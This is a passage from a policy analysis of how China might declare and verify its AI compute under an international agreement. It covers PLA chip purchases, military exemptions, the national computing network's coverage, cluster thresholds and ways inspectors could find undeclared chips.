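The range for NUDT is rough because WireScreen's announcement gives the number of nodes but not the number or type of chips. At the average price in C4ADS's contracts, the money would buy about 1,860 chips, equivalent to about 600 H100s if they were A100s and 1,900 if they were H100s. The university could have paid less per chip if it bought before the export controls. It would have far fewer AI chips if many of the nodes contain only ordinary processors.

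A generous estimate would assume that each of WireScreen's 540 records was a request for sixteen H100s and that suppliers delivered them all. The military would then have 8,640 H100e, or 0.24 per cent of the roughly 3.6 million H100e that Chinese companies could use. If the chips were all in one place, they could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in 14 weeks, but the requests came from many units over seven years.

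### A small military user or a partial record

The PLA's orders may be small because it uses models that civilian companies have trained, so it doesn't need much compute of its own. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in its notices. One unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis, and another wanted one to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Running such a system for a single unit takes a few servers. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial labs rather than the government are developing China's most capable models.

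Many military uses of AI need even less. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that computer vision, such as software that recognises ships in photographs, often doesn't require advanced chips.

Alternatively, the public record may contain only the small orders. The PLA would be unlikely to seek public bids for 20,000 chips for a secret project, and may instead buy its largest clusters from long-standing suppliers. Those clusters may also use Huawei chips, because Chinese rules encourage the military to buy domestic technology. Most of the studies searched for American chips, so they may have missed them. The NUDT contract shows that at least one military institution has bought far more than the typical notice suggests.

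Public contracts also miss most of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS found 56 contracts in just over six months, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 480,000 H100 equivalents. Private companies don't have to publish their contracts, which explains much of that gap, but the military doesn't have to publish its sensitive ones either.

The evidence on frontier training fits the first explanation better. Nobody has identified a leading model that the PLA trained itself, and the PLA would have little reason to repeat work that DeepSeek releases for free. A large cluster would also be hard to hide completely. A 20,000 H100e cluster built from Huawei 910Cs would draw roughly 40 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But an analyst who found the building might not learn who used it, so the public record can't rule out a cluster of that size.

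### Does the PLA depend on Nvidia?

Nvidia denies that the PLA relies on its chips. Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. When WireScreen's report came out in June 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" and said China had millions more domestic chips than its military needed. The company also argued that advanced AI systems typically use 100,000 chips or more, far above the numbers in the records.

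Costello replied that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, and asked how many advanced chips in the PLA's hands Nvidia would consider acceptable. Bresnick argues that the PLA benefits both from the American chips it gets directly and from the civilian models that developers train on American chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also concluded in November that the military was seeking Nvidia chips because Chinese chips were still behind, as AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported.

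The two sides are partly answering different questions, because the PLA can use Nvidia chips without depending on them. The notices are good evidence that many units want to use them. "A few dozen" looks too low, since Northwestern Polytechnical alone bought or rented access to 58 restricted chips in 2026. But the records don't show whether chips were delivered, so they don't fully support Costello's claim.

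Nvidia is probably right that Chinese chips could meet a modest military demand. Even if the PLA needed all 45,000 H100e in Corvino's allowance, about 58,000 Ascend 910Cs would be enough, which is 9 per cent of the number in ChinaTalk's count. "Millions to spare" is harder to believe, because Huawei can't make enough chips for its commercial customers. Huang's position may also have changed since June. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compared his statements to Congress in December with earlier ones.

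### Military work on civilian machines

The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies and medical care, has a 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) agreement to buy computing time from Paratera, a listed Chinese company that resells it. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, and the military sends its jobs there. At the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid for its H200s:

20 million yuan ÷ 10.8 yuan per chip-hour ≈ 1.85 million chip-hours

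That is two-thirds of the chip-hours in V3's final run, and more compute than any of the military's known H100 orders could provide in a year. The agreement may cover slower chips or set a maximum that the military never reaches. Even so, inspections of every military base in China might not find the hardware. Burgiss reports that Beijing Parallel Technology, apparently the same company, also rents H800s to a civilian university, so the military and the university may share machines.

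In July 2024, another PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s as well. A core is one of the many small processors inside an ordinary server chip. Ten million core-hours is a fairly modest amount, which eighteen 64-core servers could supply in a year.

China's civilian supercomputing centres have had military users for years, according to the US government. In April 2021 the Commerce Department blacklisted several of them, including those in Jinan and Shenzhen, for helping to build supercomputers that the military used. The Shenzhen centre now runs LineShine. An operator may not know that a job is military. Ma says small companies can use the National Supercomputing Internet, and WireScreen found one-person firms that exist only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. Such a firm could presumably book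 computing time without naming its client.

Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and found that at least 88, about 10 per cent, had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Such a tie doesn't show that a data centre does military work.

"Military facility" is therefore a poor category for counting compute. It would leave out the chips at Paratera that run military jobs, but could include an army hospital server used only to analyse X-rays. Classifying chips by the institution that holds them doesn't work well either. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school, while its cybersecurity school rented the sixteen H200s to adapt and train models. An inspector also can't sort chips by purpose, because the same airflow simulation can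 help design an airliner or a missile.

### What a military exemption would do

Governments would probably ask for a military exemption. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used only for military purposes, and the United States would be as reluctant as China to show its defence computers to foreign inspectors.

Exempting only chips on military bases might remove little compute from the declaration. If the PLA used all of Corvino's 45,000 H100e and kept them on bases, the declaration would omit 1.25 per cent of the chips that Chinese companies and the military use. But a single cluster of those chips could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in 19 days.

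The exemption would do more damage to inspectors' ability to prove a breach. Under a declaration with no exemptions, any undeclared AI chip in China above the threshold is a violation. With a military exemption, China could answer that the chip belonged to the army, and inspectors would have no right to check. China could give the same answer if sales records showed that Nvidia and Huawei had delivered, say, 100,000 more chips than it declared, and nobody could tell whether the extra chips were in a large military programme or a hidden commercial one.

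Companies could also move chips into the exempt category. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is about 2,500 ordinary servers, which trucks could carry to a base. A company could more easily leave the servers in place, sign a defence contract and put a military guard on the gate. It could then return the building to civilian use as soon as its training run ended.

A broader exemption would make this even simpler. If it applied to any organisation with defence ties, it could cover the seven defence universities and many of the 88 organisations that Strider and SCSP found. If it applied to any building that ran military jobs, one small contract could exempt a huge commercial data centre. The same rule would remove American data centres from the US declaration, because the Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

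Arms control treaties offer some alternatives to exempting military sites entirely. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined, has no general exemption for them. Inspectors can demand access, but the host may cover equipment and remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. In an AI inspection, the host could similarly let inspectors read chip serial numbers while keeping screens off and job records locked away. Nuclear safeguards do allow a state to withdraw material for certain military uses, such as submarine fuel, but the state must tell inspectors the total amount.

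An AI agreement could require commercial data centres, universities and civilian supercomputers to list all their chips, including any that ran military jobs, but let them keep the names of military customers secret. That would be enough for a limit on the number of chips. A limit on training runs would also require operators to report the size and length of any very large job, whoever ordered it. Only chips that the armed forces owned and ran on their own sites could be exempt, up to a fixed amount.

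The limit would have to apply to each site as well as to the total. If the PLA were allowed 10,000 H100e in one cluster, it could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in 12 weeks. If each site were limited to 1,000, the same run would take more than two years. Inspectors could partly check the site limit from outside a base, since 1,000 H100e of Huawei chips need only about two megawatts. A new 40-megawatt power line and rows of cooling machines would suggest a larger cluster, though some bases would need them for other things, such as a large radar or a wind tunnel.

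## What share of the compute the network covers

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much Chinese AI compute the national computing network covers. The percentages below are new arithmetic on other people's estimates, mainly ChinaTalk's, and they inherit any errors in those estimates. The formula is:

Coverage = H100e that China would declare ÷ H100e that Chinese developers use anywhere

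### The pools and their overlaps

The first four pools in this table add up to 2.84 million H100e, which is the denominator for most of the shares below. The other pools are mainly different ways of dividing the same chips, so adding them would count chips twice.

| Pool | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Evidence | Place relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Good: company accounts | In China, partly connected |
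| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Fair: real speeds uncertain | In China, partly connected |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Weak: simulation from known cases | In China, connection unknown |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million | Weak: simulation from known projects | Outside |
| *Overlapping:* clusters of the four big companies | No central figure | 0.55 to 1 million | Weak: spending and satellite images | Mostly in hubs, connection unknown |
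| *Overlapping:* four state research machines | No central figure | 47,000 to 71,000 | Fair: published specifications | Outside the ten planned clusters, connection varies |
| *Overlapping:* smaller labs | No total | n/a | Leaks and scattered disclosures | Often in rented halls, at home or abroad |
| *Overlapping:* military | Not quantified | n/a | Incomplete procurement records | Unknown |

The first three rows probably already include most military chips, because ChinaTalk counted chips by how they reached China, not by who uses them. They probably also include the chips in the research machines, except LineShine, whose processors are not on ChinaTalk's list.

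The first four pools may also overlap a little. The clearest risk of double counting is with Megaspeed, whose allegedly missing chips could be in both the smuggled and the rented figures. But removing all 111,000 H100e of these chips from the rented pool would raise the share of compute inside China by less than three percentage points.

### From everything in China to what the platform monitors

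If China declared every AI chip on its territory, including the smuggled ones, coverage would be:

(460,000 + 452,000 + 904,000) ÷ 2,842,000 ≈ 64 per cent

If the holders of smuggled chips kept them off the list, it would be:

(460,000 + 904,000) ÷ 2,842,000 ≈ 48 per cent

The smuggled chips stay in the denominator because developers still use them.

China might instead declare only what its national platform monitors. The National Data Administration's August figures, which Xinhua reported, put that at 59 per cent of the AI compute in the country, so:

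0.59 × 1,816,000 ÷ 2,842,000 ≈ 38 per cent

The table adds two other ways of drawing the boundary. The last column shows how much each result changes if the rented compute is between 0.6 and 1.8 million H100e.

| What China declares | H100e | Coverage | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip in China | 1.82 million | 64% | 50 to 75% |
| Chips in the hubs and the three electricity zones | 1.54 million | 54% | 43 to 64% |
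| Every chip in China except smuggled ones | 1.36 million | 48% | 38 to 56% |
| Chips the national platform monitors | 1.07 million | 38% | 30 to 44% |
| Chips the national platform can schedule | 0.13 million | 4% | 3 to 5% |

The last row comes from the National Data Administration's report on 2025. According to CCPIT, the platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, or about 7 per cent of the 1.59 million PFLOPS in the country. If the network were defined as only the compute that the state can send work to, it would be a very small part of what Chinese developers use.

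The 38 per cent figure is based on the assumption that smuggled chips are as likely as any others to be on the platform. If no smuggled chips are on the platform, and 59 per cent of the remaining chips in China are, coverage falls to 28 per cent. The true share is probably between the two, because the official totals may well include some smuggled chips.

Officials may also have better records than the 59 per cent figure suggests. He Baohong, the chief engineer of CAICT, said in September, according to Xinhua, that the industry ministry's separate platform made it possible to establish how much computing power the whole country has. If the platform covers every private data hall, China could declare between 48 and 64 per cent, depending on the smuggled chips. But nobody has published what share of capacity the platform covers.

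### Figures from different dates

The platform calculation applies a share from the summer of 2026 to a chip count that mostly ends in 2025. China's official total grew by 54 per cent between December and July, so the difference in dates could affect the result.

CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported that at the end of March the platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or 73 per cent (officials said about 72). This share is from closer to the date of the chip count, and using it would raise coverage from 38 to 47 per cent.

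This also changes the explanation for the falling share. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, gave the same 1.37 million as the current figure in June, which made it look as if officials had compared a June numerator with a March total. In fact both numbers were already public in April. The fall from 73 to 59 per cent was therefore mostly real. From March to the August announcement, the amounts changed like this:

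- China's total grew from 1.88 to 2.45 million PFLOPS, an increase of 570,000.
- The monitored amount grew from 1.37 to 1.45 million PFLOPS, an increase of 80,000.

The platform gained only about one PFLOPS for every seven that China added. Some of the new sites may not have been connected yet.

Another way to deal with the dates is to use official figures for everything in China. The monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS is about 1.46 million H100e, and the July total is about 2.47 million. With ChinaTalk's April estimate for rented compute:

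1.46 ÷ (2.47 + 1.03) ≈ 42 per cent

If rented compute had also grown by 54 per cent, to 1.58 million H100e, the result would be 36 per cent. The original 38 per cent is between these two results, so the mismatch in dates doesn't seem to have distorted it badly.

That figure may already be out of date. 周 and 赵 reported that China's total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, but gave no new figure for the monitored part. On 10 November, CCTV News gave a total of 3.1 million PFLOPS (3,100 EFLOPS) of "computing power", without specifying AI computing. If that total covers only AI computing, and the platform was still connecting one in seven new PFLOPS, the monitored share would have fallen to about 50 per cent.

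### With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate

Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, against ChinaTalk's 452,000. Using it raises the amount inside China to 2.02 million and the total to 3.05 million:

2,024,000 ÷ 3,050,000 ≈ 66 per cent if China declares everything on its territory

1,364,000 ÷ 3,050,000 ≈ 45 per cent if it leaves out smuggled chips

The higher estimate moves the two results in opposite directions, because the extra chips are inside China but are also the ones most likely to be missing from a list. The full range of the estimate makes this clearer:

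| Smuggled compute (H100e) | Everything in China | Without smuggled chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 64% | 48% | 16 points |
| 660,000 | 66% | 45% | 22 points |
| 1.6 million | 74% | 34% | 40 points |

The last column shows roughly how much a fully successful amnesty would add to coverage. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the compute in China, and a declaration that left them out would cover about a third of the compute Chinese developers use.

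### Weighting by usefulness for frontier models

All these results treat one H100e as being as good as another. But for pretraining, stronger chips mean fewer machines to connect and repair, so it helps to compare how many of each type would make up 20,000 H100e, about enough to pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in six weeks:

| Hardware | H100e per chip | Chips for 20,000 H100e | Effect of pretraining weights on coverage |
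|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell B200s abroad | 2.5 | 8,000 | Lower |
| Average smuggled chip | 1.4 | 14,000 | Depends on whether holders declare them |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 26,000 | Lower |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 133,000 | Lower |

The figure for smuggled chips, about 1.4 H100e per chip, is Epoch AI's median of 663,000 H100e divided by its median of 466,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or similar models, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

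There is enough data to put numbers on two of these adjustments. One extreme is to give H20s no weight at all, which removes 224,000 H100e from the compute inside China. Rating the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100, as in DeepSeek's tests, instead of the specified 77 per cent removes another 109,000. With both adjustments:

1,483,000 ÷ 2,509,000 ≈ 59 per cent for everything in China

1,031,000 ÷ 2,509,000 ≈ 41 per cent without smuggled chips

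The change is fairly small, five percentage points in the first case and seven in the second. The calculation leaves out the older 910B and chips from smaller Chinese makers, which may also fall short of their specifications but have had few public tests. Including them would probably lower coverage further.

The chips abroad are harder to weight. H100e already accounts for a Blackwell's faster arithmetic, so any extra weight would have to come from better software, better links or larger clusters. The three deals with published chip counts are all for Blackwells, but they make up only 13 per cent of the rented pool. Much of the rest could be older chips or small rentals that could not be combined for one training run. With the two adjustments above, a network that covered everything in China would have only half of the total if one H100e abroad were worth about 1.45 H100e in China.

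1,483,000 ÷ 1,026,000 ≈ 1.45

That is plausible for the best foreign clusters but perhaps not for the whole pool.

It is unclear whether smuggled chips should be weighted above or below their H100e figure. The chips are powerful, which argues for a higher weight, but many buyers order a few hundred at a time and Nvidia won't service the chips, which argues for a lower one. If smuggled chips were useless for pretraining, coverage would be 57 per cent whether or not the declaration listed them (before the H20 and 910C adjustments). If they were worth more than their H100e figure suggests, a declaration without them would cover less than 48 per cent.

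The platform's share of frontier-relevant compute would be lower than its 38 per cent share of all compute if it connected state-supported local centres first and private training clusters last. The 1.37 million PFLOPS that it monitored in March averages about 1,200 PFLOPS, or roughly 1,200 H100e, for each of the 1,129 facilities in the 2025 report. That average could hide a few very large sites, and some of the facilities may have no AI chips. No public breakdown by chip or owner exists to check the platform's share of frontier-relevant compute.

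Coverage is much higher when chips are weighted for inference. If each of the 1.5 million H20s counts as one H100 and every other chip keeps its usual value, coverage rises to 75 per cent for all chips in China and 64 per cent without smuggled chips.

### The unknowns that matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values. For the smuggled, domestic and legal pools, it uses ChinaTalk's 90 per cent ranges.

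| Input | Low to high | Everything in China | Without smuggled chips | Platform only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 0.6 to 1.8 million | 75 to 50% | 56 to 38% | 44 to 30% |
| Smuggled | 0.19 to 1.35 million | 60 to 73% | 53 to 37% | 36 to 43% |
| Domestic | 0.56 to 1.1 million | 59 to 66% | 41 to 51% | 35 to 39% |
| Legal imports | 0.40 to 0.57 million | 63 to 65% | 47 to 50% | 37 to 39% |
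| Share of compute in China with records | 59 to 100% | n/a | n/a | 38 to 64% |

The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad has the largest effect on the first two results, and it is also ChinaTalk's least certain estimate. US licence applications under the November rule could make the estimate more precise, but the rule could also change how much compute the companies rent. If they gave up half of their rented compute and replaced none of it, coverage of everything in China would rise from 64 to 78 per cent without China declaring any more chips.

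For the platform, the most important unknown is how many sites in China have usable records. The Chinese government could largely settle this by itself, unlike the other unknowns. It could compare the platform's list of sites with the energy reviews and electricity records it already holds, then connect any sites missing from the list. If every site were connected and reported all its chips, coverage would reach 64 per cent, the maximum possible without including chips abroad.

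Smuggling affects the share of compute the network covers through the number of smuggled chips and their holders' willingness to declare them. Willingness to declare is probably more important for an agreement. At ChinaTalk's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips, the share is 16 percentage points higher if all of them are declared than if none are. If none are declared, the share varies by about the same amount across the whole uncertainty range for their number.

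The estimates for rented and smuggled compute are the two weakest, and both could also be wrong in the same direction. A declaration that left out smuggled chips would cover only 30 per cent of the compute Chinese developers use if both amounts were at the top of their ranges, and 63 per cent if both were at the bottom. Both extremes are unlikely, but better figures for the chips inside China's registered data centres would hardly narrow the gap between them.

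## Largest-cluster declarations and complete inventories

Under an agreement, China could declare either its biggest AI sites or nearly all of its AI chips. A largest-cluster declaration includes only sites above a high threshold, such as 10,000 or 100,000 H100e. A complete inventory includes every holding of AI chips above a very low threshold, perhaps a few servers' worth, wherever the chips are and whoever holds them.

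Whether inspectors need a largest-cluster declaration or a complete inventory depends on what the agreement limits. If it bans very large training runs at single sites, a largest-cluster declaration shows them where to look, and the list would be short. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026. Of the best-documented sites, only VNET's Ulanqab campus probably had more than 100,000 H100e by August, assuming it uses Huawei's 910C.

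A limit on the country's total compute, or on each developer's, needs a complete inventory, because small sites count towards the limit. A complete inventory would also make violations easier to prove, since finding 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse would be enough to show a breach. If only clusters above 10,000 H100e had to be declared, the owner would have had no duty to list those chips.

### Correctness and completeness

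In nuclear safeguards, a declaration is correct if everything on it is true and complete if nothing is missing. Correctness is much the easier of the two to check. Suppose China listed the roughly 113,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had at Horinger in August, but one per cent of them weren't there. Inspectors could pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing

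They can't test completeness this way, because nobody can draw a random sample from chips that aren't on the list.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors measure declared material and watch the facilities that hold it. To find secret facilities, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on the limited information they collect themselves. China has little experience of checks for secret facilities at home. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which of its civilian facilities to offer for inspection, so leaving one off the list isn't a violation.

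A largest-cluster declaration is complete if it includes every site above its size threshold, even if it omits most of the country's chips.

No method of checking completeness gives certainty, so governments must decide how much doubt they can accept. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow. An article in War on the Rocks points out that both sides' numbers were political judgments and did not come from seismology. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A largest-cluster declaration is a similar compromise because it covers only sites that other countries have a good chance of seeing.

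### Proposed thresholds

Researchers have been working on these problems for only a few years. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training and that developers keep records to prove how each copy was produced. Shavit also proposed that governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large untracked stock, which is the only one of the three measures that deals with whether an inventory is complete.

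*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small ones can work together.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They separate checking declared uses of compute from ruling out undeclared ones, and describe six largely independent "layers" of verification:

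- security features built into the chips
- devices that record traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three hardware layers still need years of development and testing. The other three could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The most detailed model of a complete inventory is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Countries would register every cluster of more than 16 H100e within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). For each cluster, they would report the location, the type and number of chips, the serial numbers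 where available, and how the chips are connected.

MIRI chose 16 because few private individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also take 16 H100s about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which the draft bans training runs. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 times as many operations, so the ban would have applied to it.

In 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to make it harder to train a model on many small, unregistered clusters. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating. It would matter a lot for the H20s that many Chinese companies have:

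16 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 107 H20s allowed under the arithmetic limit

1,280 GB ÷ 96 GB per chip ≈ 13 H20s allowed under the memory limit

The draft's timetable looks optimistic for China. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would take two years to reach the smallest. China's action plan gives officials until 2028 to connect nearly all "public" compute, and it doesn't cover chips that companies keep for themselves. A treaty would add pressure, but probably not enough for the government to finish years of planned work in ten days.

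### Dividing 100,000 H100e among several sites

A developer with 100,000 H100e could put them all on one site, 10,000 on each of ten sites, or 1,000 on each of a hundred. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, two of which limit how many operations a cluster can perform per second. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* uses 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰.

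An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 10¹⁷ is about 101 H100e. If a declaration used each of these numbers as its reporting threshold, it would include the following sites:

| Reporting threshold | In H100e | One site of 100,000 | Ten sites of 10,000 | A hundred sites of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (Aguirre's ban) | 101,000 | No | No | No |
| 10¹⁹ (Miotti's ban) | 10,100 | Yes | No | No |
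| 10¹⁸ (Aguirre's licence) | 1,010 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10¹⁷ (Miotti's licence) | 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's register | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the entries marked "No" miss the threshold by about 1 per cent. At 8-bit precision, where an H100 is twice as fast, they would all change to "Yes". A treaty that gave the threshold without the precision could lead to a dispute about the developer's largest site.

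Baker and colleagues avoid the problem of division by counting chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. By that definition, the developer has a cluster of 100,000 H100e in all three cases. This rule is better than one based on sites alone, but harder to enforce. An inspector in a hall with 1,000 H100e would have to find out who controls them and what other chips that organisation controls, which is harder because labs often rent through landlords and cloud providers.

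### What scattered sites can do

Dividing the chips makes little difference to a developer that only wants to serve a model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Any of the hundred sites could therefore serve users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Pretraining can also be divided, though less easily. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers can train large models across scattered sites, at a cost that rises with dispersion. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and a 2025 study concluded that developers could link 23 very large ones for a single run. Scher and Thiergart consider a case close to the example here, with 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. They argue that if this made training 30 per cent more expensive,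 a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

A model like Kimi K3 takes about 845,000 H100e-days to pretrain. With all 100,000 H100e available:

845,000 × 1.3 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 11 days if scattering adds 30 per cent

845,000 × 3 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 25 days if it triples the compute needed

This is only a calculation. No published frontier model seems to have been trained across a hundred separate sites, and Chinese engineers already find it difficult to keep 100,000 chips working together in one place. But a threshold of 10,000 H100e can't be justified by assuming that smaller sites are harmless.

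### The argument for the network as an anchor

China could use the national computing network as an anchor, which means starting its declaration from the network's records and adding to them from other sources. The case for doing so has three premises:

- The state knows what is in the network.
- The network holds most of the compute that matters.
- Inspectors can find the rest by other means, or it is too small to matter.

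The state knows enough to list the sites but probably not yet enough to list the chips. The platforms may not collect manufacturers' serial numbers, although it would be easy to add them.

A more serious objection is that the records come from operators and local governments, which like to announce large numbers. Under an agreement that limits compute, overstatement could hide real chips. If a city listed 20,000 H100e that didn't exist, China's declared total could match the makers' sales records while 20,000 real H100e went undeclared. Inspectors could catch this by checking a sample of chips at each site, as in the Horinger example. So the premise holds up fairly well, as long as foreign inspectors can enter the buildings.

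The claim that the network holds most of the compute that matters is weaker. By the central estimate, the national platform monitors about 38 per cent of the compute that Chinese developers use. The rest certainly includes the chips these developers rent abroad and may well include private training clusters.

Beijing can order private firms to report their compute even if they don't belong to the network. Regulators have already questioned Tencent and ByteDance about their purchases of Nvidia chips. An order could cover a company's own clusters, the data halls it leases and its contracts abroad, so low coverage today doesn't prevent China from making a much fuller declaration.

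This reply is largely right, but it changes the role of the network. Companies would report mainly because of the legal order, and the network would provide a reporting format, software and trained staff. An order also reveals only what companies admit to, and holders of smuggled chips might still not report them.

Other governments would also worry about chips that Beijing itself was hiding. Scher and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. In their draft, each government finds the clusters that its own companies and citizens haven't reported, while other countries check that it isn't concealing any. Barnett adds that states might stockpile chips before an agreement starts, or refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centres. The network could help Beijing find chips that companies hide from it, but it can't reassure Washington about chips that Beijing knowingly leaves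 out of its declarations.

Whether the remaining compute is too small to matter depends on the number of chips, not their share of the total. For example, 20,000 H100e could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in six weeks, and that is less than 1 per cent of the compute in China.

The amount needed is also falling. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The cluster needed to match K3 in six weeks would then shrink like this:

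20,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 6,700 H100e after one year

20,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 2,200 H100e after two years

Supporters of the anchor can answer that the frontier will have advanced by then, and that developers with more compute will still have better models. That is a good answer if the agreement is meant to keep a balance between China and the United States, but a poor one if it is meant to stop anyone from building models above a fixed level of danger. A cluster that is too small to matter now could be large enough to build such a model in two years.

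### Finding undeclared compute

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign verifiers, depending on the size of the cluster in H100e:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Very | Somewhat | No |
| Power data | Very | Very | No | No |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very |
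| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |

These ratings are judgments rather than test results, and some are hard to explain. For example, for clusters of 100 H100e, the draft rates supply-chain records as less useful to a country's own authorities than to foreign verifiers, even though the authorities would have better access to them.

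Chip sales and production records are the best way to learn that chips are missing, but they often don't show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78 per cent of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them but, in a search limited to large sites, located only 15 per cent. They estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which is far too many to rule out a hidden training cluster.

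*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounts that nuclear plants keep of their material. Chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium in a processing plant is partly in liquids and waste that inspectors can only measure approximately. But the accounts would have to be very accurate, because 20,000 H100e is only 2.3 per cent of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A factory could hide that many by reporting good chips as faulty. MIRI's draft therefore counts broken chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction.

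Inspectors could use records from outside China for Nvidia's chips, but they would need access to Chinese factories for Huawei's, at least once Chinese memory replaces the foreign stockpile. Smuggled chips may have left no formal record after the first sale. Production monitoring would still help from the day it began, because hidden stocks could no longer grow unnoticed. Inspectors would then mainly have to find chips already hidden when the agreement started.

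**Satellite images** work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a classifier, a program that sorts images, found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They warn that the result comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Ten megawatts is about 10,000 H100s, but the equivalent for China depends on the chip. With the ratios that Epoch AI's estimates imply for existing sites, 10 megawatts would power:

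- about 1,900 H100e of Nvidia H20s
- about 4,800 to 5,600 H100e of Huawei 910Cs
- about 11,800 H100e of Nvidia's newer chips

China's reliance on less efficient chips therefore makes its clusters easier to see. In the example above, satellites should find the single site whichever of these chips it used. They should also find the ten sites of 10,000 H100e if those sites used 910Cs, which would need about 20 megawatts per site, but perhaps not if the sites used Blackwells. Satellites would probably miss most of the hundred small sites, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

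Large undeclared sites in China have been found before. In July 2021 an outside analyst publicly identified a field of missile silos near Hami in Xinjiang, and commercial satellite images show its construction, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. But a developer trying to hide a data centre could put it inside an ordinary factory or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could prevent a search from finding even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

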